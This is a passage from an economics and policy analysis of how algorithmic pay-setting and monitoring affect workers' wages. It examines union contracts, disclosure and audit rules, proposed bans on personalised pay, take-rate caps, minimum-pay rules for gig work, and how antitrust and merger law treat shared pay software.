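Contracts can limit both monitoring and its effect on pay. The 2023 agreement between UPS and the Teamsters bars cameras that face the driver and generally prevents UPS from dismissing drivers solely because of location-tracking data, except in cases of dishonesty. More importantly for wages, it sets pay by job and length of service. Even if better monitoring reduced the premium UPS needed to pay for effort, the company could not lower wages until the contract expired. This helps explain how UPS drivers can report so much monitoring and still earn far more than Amazon drivers.

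Unions can also obtain data, because American employers must give a recognised union information relevant to bargaining, which can include pay, discipline and staffing records. A union that collected every disciplinary case could estimate how often the software wrongly flagged workers, but not how many workers who were slacking it missed. The main limitation is that only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union.

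### What an auditor would get

The table assumes that employers comply and, for the convention, that a country has ratified it.

| Rule | η | Markdown | Personalised pay | Efficiency-wage premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, routine disclosure | Number of workers, but not quits | Average income, but not revenue or costs | Main parameters, but not all offers | Reasons for deactivations, but not missed slackers |
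| Platform Work Directive, court order | Quits and pay, if relevant to the case | Fares and costs, if relevant | Every offer, if relevant | Monitoring records, if relevant |
| Convention No. 193 | No | Information on pay only | General information on systems | No |
| AI Act | No | No | Explanations of some decisions | System logs, but not missed slackers |
| Warehouse quota laws | No | No | No | Required pace and actual speed |
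| California's privacy rules | No | No | Explanations of some decisions | No |
| New York City's audit law | No | No | No | No |
| American unions' right to information | Quits and pay, if relevant to bargaining | Pay, but rarely revenue per hour | Pay records | Disciplinary records, but not missed slackers |

Even a court order would not reveal how burdensome workers find their effort or create random variation in pay. If a company had never run a pay experiment and had always changed wages everywhere at once, its complete records might not be enough to estimate η.

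### Employers' objections

Employers object that these duties are expensive, and small companies have the most reason to worry. An expert who charges €30,000 costs a platform with 300 workers €100 per worker, but costs one with 30,000 workers €1 per worker. The European Union partly allows for this by exempting smaller platforms from paying for experts and letting countries require less frequent reports from them. Companies that operate across borders may also face different versions of the same duty. Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive*, written for a law firm that represents employers, stresses how uncertain national implementation remains.

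Workers could bear some of the cost of compliance. If compliance cost an employer 30 cents per hour worked, the basic markdown rule with an η of 2 would lower the wage by 20 cents. A fixed annual cost would not change the most profitable wage, but it might keep a small rival out of the market. Workers would then have fewer employers to choose from, and η could fall. A rule meant to expose wage-setting power could therefore increase that power, which is a good reason to put the heaviest duties on large companies.

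The trade-secret objection is strongest against publishing a detailed pay formula, because rivals could copy it or use it to match each other's pay cuts more easily. It is weaker against giving data to a court or regulator. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data in an automated decision. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. The Platform Work Directive likewise requires courts to have ways of protecting confidential evidence. A court could therefore let an independent expert examine a platform's pay offers in private and report only whether drivers who refused fewer offers were offered less.

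## Rules on pay, and competition law

A driver who learns how an app sets her pay may still have no better offer. Other rules regulate pay itself or competition between employers. Most of them limit how an employer can use its monopsony power but don't change η, the measure of that power.

| Rule | What it would limit |
|---|---|
| Ban on personalised pay | Offers based on the least each worker will accept |
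| Cap on the take rate | The platform's share of the fare |
| Minimum pay for engaged time | Low pay for accepted jobs |
| Minimum pay that counts waiting | Low hourly pay, including unpaid waiting |
| Collective bargaining | Pay cuts that workers can only answer one at a time |
| Ban on coordinated pay-setting | Employers holding wages down together |
| Merger control | The loss of a rival employer |

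### Bans on personalised pay

Colorado has come closest to a ban. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1210* (2026), "a person shall not engage in individualized wage setting". The ban covered software that analysed "surveillance data" and had more than an incidental influence on a worker's pay. Such data included anything an employer observed, bought or inferred about someone's personal characteristics, online behaviour or biometrics. The bill protected contractors as well as employees, though not public-sector workers. It also counted task assignments as part of the wage if they directly affected earnings, so a platform could not have avoided the ban by tailoring the trips it assigned instead of the fares it paid.

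The bill would still have let employers base pay on seniority or job performance if they explained beforehand what data the software used and how. It allowed consumer prices to vary with supply and demand but had no matching exception for wages. Surge pay might still have been lawful if every nearby driver got the same rate, but a court could have treated a driver's location as personal data.

The Colorado House gave the bill its final approval by 41 votes to 23 on 7 May, and Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on 2 June, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026). Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026) quotes his objection that it "would punish differentially lower prices, not just higher prices". The privacy group EPIC, which had testified for the bill, replied in *Colorado Governor Vetoes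 Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) that the bill exempted a long list of discounts.

Polis's objection is stronger for wages. In an earlier example, a firm used software to find the five workers out of 100 who would leave unless they got a raise. The bill would probably have outlawed that, and the five might have lost their raises. But the firm would then have had to lose them or raise everyone's pay, and in some firms the other 95 would have gained. Javier Mabrey, one of the sponsors, promised to bring the bill back next session (Common Dreams, 2026), by which time Colorado will have a new governor.

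The New York State Senate bill *S. 9132* (2026) would forbid employers to set or recommend pay with an algorithm "in combination with personal or behavioral data". It exempts tools that use only job requirements, performance, qualifications, labour market conditions or the local cost of living, and it does not count customer reviews as performance. Workers could sue for their losses or $3,000 per violation, whichever is larger. The employer would have to prove that a difference in pay had only lawful causes, which matters because only the employer has the full record of offers. A platform might still argue that a driver's acceptance rate measures performance. LegiList's *S 9132* (2026) records no progress beyond a Senate committee.

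California, Colorado, Georgia and Illinois all considered bills on AI and pay in 2025, according to National Law Review's *State Lawmakers Seek to Regulate Employer Use of AI for Wage Decisions* (2026). No state appears to have enacted a ban on personalised pay. Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey passed laws on personalised prices in 2026, but these cover the prices shoppers are charged, mostly in food and retail, according to FPF's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026). California's SB 947, the successor to the vetoed No Robo Bosses Act, became law in September 2026 and takes effect in July 2027. It mainly concerns discipline and dismissal, judging by the summary in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), and late amendments removed its provisions on deactivating app workers.

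### What a ban would do to hiring

According to Richards in *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis*, the US Chamber of Commerce opposed Colorado's bill because it might discourage innovation and leave employers unsure of the law. A weightier economic objection is that a ban could reduce hiring. In the earlier example of ten workers with reservation wages from $11 to $20, perfectly personalised pay doubled employment from five to ten, and a ban would cut it back to five. The economic case for a ban is that it would also return a combined $10 an hour to the five workers who would have had jobs anyway.

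Real employers cannot know reservation wages exactly. Suppose the employer's data let it sort the ten workers into only two groups and offer each group its own wage. Each worker still brings in $20 an hour, and when two wages are equally profitable, the employer picks the lower one.

| | One wage for all | Groups of $11–15 and $16–20 | Groups of $11–13 and $14–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages offered | $15 | $15 and $17 | $13 and $16 |
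| Workers hired | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Employer's profit per hour | $25 | $31 | $33 |
| Workers' surplus per hour | $10 | $11 | $6 |

In the middle column nobody's pay falls and two more people find work, so a ban would hurt workers. In the last column a ban would eliminate one job but raise workers' surplus by $4 an hour. The difference is whether the employer can use the data to identify people who will accept unusually low pay. This is a reason to ban particular inputs, such as past refusals, debts or signs of financial need, rather than every use of personal data. A narrow ban would also meet part of Polis's objection. But employers could often use data that the law still allowed to infer who would accept low pay, so a narrow ban would also require audits of actual offers.

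### Capping the take rate or guaranteeing pay

Fisher compares a cap on ride-hailing platforms' take rate with a minimum wage for engaged time. He calculates that capping Uber's take rate at about 19%, a cut of 15 percentage points, would raise drivers' hourly earnings by 14%. The minimum wage would probably lower hourly earnings.

In one model, a driver's hourly earnings depend on the fare, the driver's share of it and the fraction of time spent with a passenger. A cap on the platform's share of the fare raises the driver's share. A minimum pay rate for time with a passenger only requires the fare multiplied by the driver's share to reach a set amount, so the platform can comply by charging passengers more.

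By Fisher's figures for 2017, the fare for each hour with a passenger was $43.59, and drivers received 66% of it, or $28.77. If a city required Uber to pay drivers 10% more, or $31.65, Uber could keep its take rate and raise the fare to $47.95. Some passengers would stop using Uber, and drivers would wait longer between trips. If the fraction of time with a passenger fell from 51% to 46%, drivers would earn $14.56 an hour overall, slightly less than the $14.67 they earned before.

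A cap on the take rate also leads to higher fares. With a take rate of 19% and costs of 18% of the fare, Uber would keep only 1% of the fare, so it would raise fares to make its costs a smaller share of them. Drivers still gain in Fisher's model, though by about 9% rather than 14% when the model is solved exactly. Their living standards would improve by less, because gig work typically supplies about a quarter of their income. Even a 14% rise in gig earnings would add only 3.5% to the total.

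Drivers in the model would not want a take rate of zero, because fares would rise, passengers would leave and new drivers would join. If passengers have many alternatives, the take rate that maximises drivers' earnings also maximises the combined gain for drivers, passengers and the platform. A regulator could therefore ask drivers what cap they want without worrying that they would exaggerate. If passengers had few alternatives, drivers would ask for a cap below the efficient level, knowing that passengers would bear much of the cost.

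Several cities have capped what delivery apps charge restaurants, so a cap is feasible, but no city seems to have tested one on the take rate, the share of fares that a platform keeps rather than pays to drivers. The law would have to specify whether insurance, discounts and fees count toward the take rate, since much of the dispute over Uber's rate comes from how they are counted. A cap on the average take rate would still let a platform pay some drivers less than others for the same trip.

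### Evidence from Seattle and New York

Seattle has tried minimum pay for engaged time twice. According to a figure from Uber, drivers' hourly earnings fell after the city's 2021 ride-hailing rule. This fits Fisher's prediction, but Uber opposed such rules.

Independent evidence comes from food delivery. Since January 2024, Seattle has required delivery apps to pay a minimum for each minute and mile of an accepted job. *Delivering Higher Pay?* (2025), by Yuan An, Andrew Garin and Brian Kovak, found that pay per delivery rose, although lower tips offset part of the increase. But drivers who were already doing a lot of this work completed fewer deliveries, waited longer without pay and drove further between jobs, and their monthly earnings did not change. Fisher predicted that earnings would fall, which did not happen, but extra waiting cancelled the raise in much the way he describes.

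New York City's ride-hailing rules account for waiting time by dividing the per-minute and per-mile rates by the share of time that drivers across the industry spend with passengers. If the target is $18 for every hour on the app and drivers have passengers 60% of the time, companies must pay $30 per hour with passengers. If drivers have passengers only half the time, the rate rises to $36. Extra waiting therefore raises the rate companies must pay, which it does not do under Seattle's rules.

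Companies can respond to pay rules by letting fewer people work, as Uber and Lyft did with their lockouts. After New York began enforcing minimum pay for couriers in December 2023, delivery apps limited how many could log in at once and made tipping less prominent. Couriers' hourly earnings, including tips, still rose by more than half within months, according to city data. But these data compare only the periods before and after the rule, and leave out the losses of people who could no longer log in when they wanted. If a courier's hourly pay rises by 50% but she can get only two thirds of her former hours, her income is unchanged, though she has more time for something else.

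The evidence favours counting waiting time towards guaranteed pay, although this takes away some of the freedom that workers value in gig work. New York has continued in that direction by extending its pay guarantee to app-based grocery delivery in January 2026 (BLR, *Employers State Law Alert*, 2026). California's 2020 ballot measure, by contrast, guarantees drivers 120% of the minimum wage only for engaged time. With a minimum wage of $16.90, a driver who is busy 60% of the time is guaranteed about $12.20 an hour plus a mileage payment, from which she must cover the cost of her car. Peterson (2026), in *New York protects gig workers. California does not*, draws the same contrast on behalf of workers.

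### Why a wage floor leaves the power in place

As Caldwell and colleagues point out, a minimum wage restrains monopsony power without removing it. While the floor lasts, it can increase employment as well as pay. At the firm with an η of 2 and a marginal revenue product of $24, raising the wage from $16 to a floor of $20 attracts 56% more workers, and the firm would hire them all because each still brings in $4 an hour more than the wage. With a floor of $25, the firm would lose money on every hour of work, so it would hire nobody. In practice the extra workers would bring in less than the first ones, so the gain in jobs would be smaller.

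A wage floor also works when software gives the firm more power to set wages. If scheduling software halved η to 1, the firm would want to pay $12 but would still have to pay $20. It might respond by giving workers worse hours, as the shop in the scheduling example did.

Wage floors can even achieve part of what a ban on personalised pay would. Suppose the law sets a $15 floor for the ten workers with different reservation wages, and the employer can still tailor every offer above that. It pays the first five $15 and the others between $16 and $20. The first five are as well off as under a ban, and all ten have jobs. With an $18 floor, workers' surplus would reach $28 an hour and all ten would still be working. But a single floor has to cover workers of very different productivity, so a nurse whose work brings in $60 an hour gets little protection from an $18 minimum.

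### What collective bargaining adds

A union can negotiate a different rate for each kind of work and revise it as conditions change. It also makes pay cuts riskier for the firm. With an η of 2, a firm that cuts pay by 10% loses about a fifth of its workers. If the workers can strike together, it risks losing all of them for a while, even though each would find it just as hard as before to move to another job. Bargaining can also cover the software, including how hard it makes people work. The gain is limited, because members would lose jobs if the union pushed pay above marginal revenue product.

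Contractors have had trouble bargaining collectively because competition law can treat price agreements among independent businesses as a cartel. Seattle tried to give ride-hailing drivers bargaining rights in 2015, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that the scheme was not exempt from antitrust law, partly because the state did not supervise it. State laws can solve that problem. California, Illinois and Massachusetts now let drivers unionise without becoming employees, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Three States Pass Laws Allowing Rideshare Drivers to Form Unions* (2026), and Massachusetts certified the first such union in May 2026.

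*Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing* (Fong, 2026) describes these laws as part of a wider effort to bargain for a whole industry instead of one company at a time. That suits ride-hailing, since a company that agreed to pay more on its own could lose passengers to a cheaper rival. Drivers could also bargain over the take rate. In Fisher's model, this would lead them to roughly the efficient level if passengers have good alternatives. The Massachusetts union is too new for there to be evidence on pay.

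### When employers share pay software

So far each employer has set its own pay. If several use the same software, it could hold wages down at all of them at once. Suppose a warehouse that cuts pay by 1% loses 4% of its workers. Three quarters of those who leave go to other warehouses, and the rest stop working. The elasticity of labor supply to the warehouse, η, is then 4, and if an hour of work brings in $24, the most profitable wage is $19.20.

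If every warehouse in the area follows the same software and they all cut pay together, workers gain nothing by switching between them. A 1% cut then loses the group only the 1% who stop working, and the group's most profitable wage is $12. If the warehouses taking part have only half of the jobs, and workers who switch spread themselves evenly, a 1% cut loses the group 2.5% of its workers, and its most profitable wage is about $17.10.

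None of this changes the η of a single warehouse, which would still attract workers from the others if it alone raised pay. An auditor who ran a pay experiment there would find an η of 4 both before and after the software was adopted, and might wrongly conclude that the software had no effect. A better test would compare areas where many employers adopted the software with areas where few did, and check whether the employers using it stopped raising pay when they were short of staff.

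Sharing pay information is not always harmful, since a small firm may learn from a salary survey that it pays too little. The danger is greatest when pay-setting software uses rivals' current, confidential pay data and most employers follow its recommendations. New York's S. 9132 refers to a "wage-fixing algorithm" but would not prevent this, because it exempts tools that rely only on labour market conditions.

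### What competition law covers

American antitrust law treats agreements between employers far more strictly than one employer's decision to pay low wages. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department published *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers*, replacing guidance from 2016. Employers that agree to fix wages, or not to hire each other's staff, may face criminal charges. The guidelines add that exchanging pay information through a third party's algorithm can be illegal even if the employers are free to ignore its recommendations. The guidelines set out the agencies' view of the law and do not bind the courts.

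The Justice Department has already acted against employers accused of coordinating pay by simpler means. In 2022 it accused poultry companies of sharing pay data through a consultancy, and three of them agreed to pay workers $84.8 million. In April 2025 prosecutors won their first jury conviction for wage-fixing, against a home-care executive in Las Vegas who had conspired with rivals to hold down nurses' pay. Neither case depended on an algorithm, and no court seems to have ruled on pay-setting software that employers share.

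Cases about software that influences other prices have had mixed results. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels had broken the law by licensing the same pricing software, whose recommendations they were free to ignore. But the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, over its use of landlords' confidential data. Under a settlement proposed that November, RealPage would stop using rivals' recent private data in its recommendations. The closest parallel to wages is a case about MultiPlan, which helps American health insurers decide what to pay for out-of-network care. In June 2025 a federal judge let doctors and hospitals pursue a claim that insurers had worked together through MultiPlan to hold down payments. In a case about wages, an employer's lawyer would stress the hotels' freedom to ignore the software, while a worker's lawyer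 would stress the pooling of confidential data.

State legislators have concentrated on housing. Consumer Reports' *How U.S. States are Tackling Algorithmic Pricing* counts 33 bills on algorithmic price-fixing by July 2025, 26 of them on rents. New Jersey's law of July 2026, described by FPF, is also limited to rental property. California's 2025 law on anticompetitive pricing algorithms, discussed in MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws*, is not confined to rents, so it could apply to software that employers use to set pay. It forbids using a shared algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others to follow the algorithm's recommendations. Workers would normally still have to prove such an agreement or coercion.

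### Why merger control misses most of the power

Authorities can block a merger that would leave workers with too few employers. They usually begin with market shares. American guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it raises a concentration index, the sum of the squared market shares, by more than 100 points to above 1,800. A merger between two warehouses that each have 4% of local jobs would raise the index by only 32 points.

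Those two warehouses may still be each other's main competitor for staff, perhaps because they are on the same bus route. Suppose each has an η of 4, as above, and half of the workers who would switch from one would go to the other. If the warehouses merge and cut pay at both, those workers have less reason to move. η then falls to 2.5, and the most profitable wage falls from $19.20 to about $17.10. An authority could detect this effect by studying where workers go when they leave instead of relying on shares.

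Most monopsony power does not come from mergers. When it comes from differences between jobs or from workers' limited knowledge of vacancies, market shares do not reflect it. A café with 1% of local jobs can have an η of 2 because its staff like the hours or have not heard of a better offer. If it then buys scheduling software that leaves them no time to look for another job, its power grows, but competition authorities have no merger to review.
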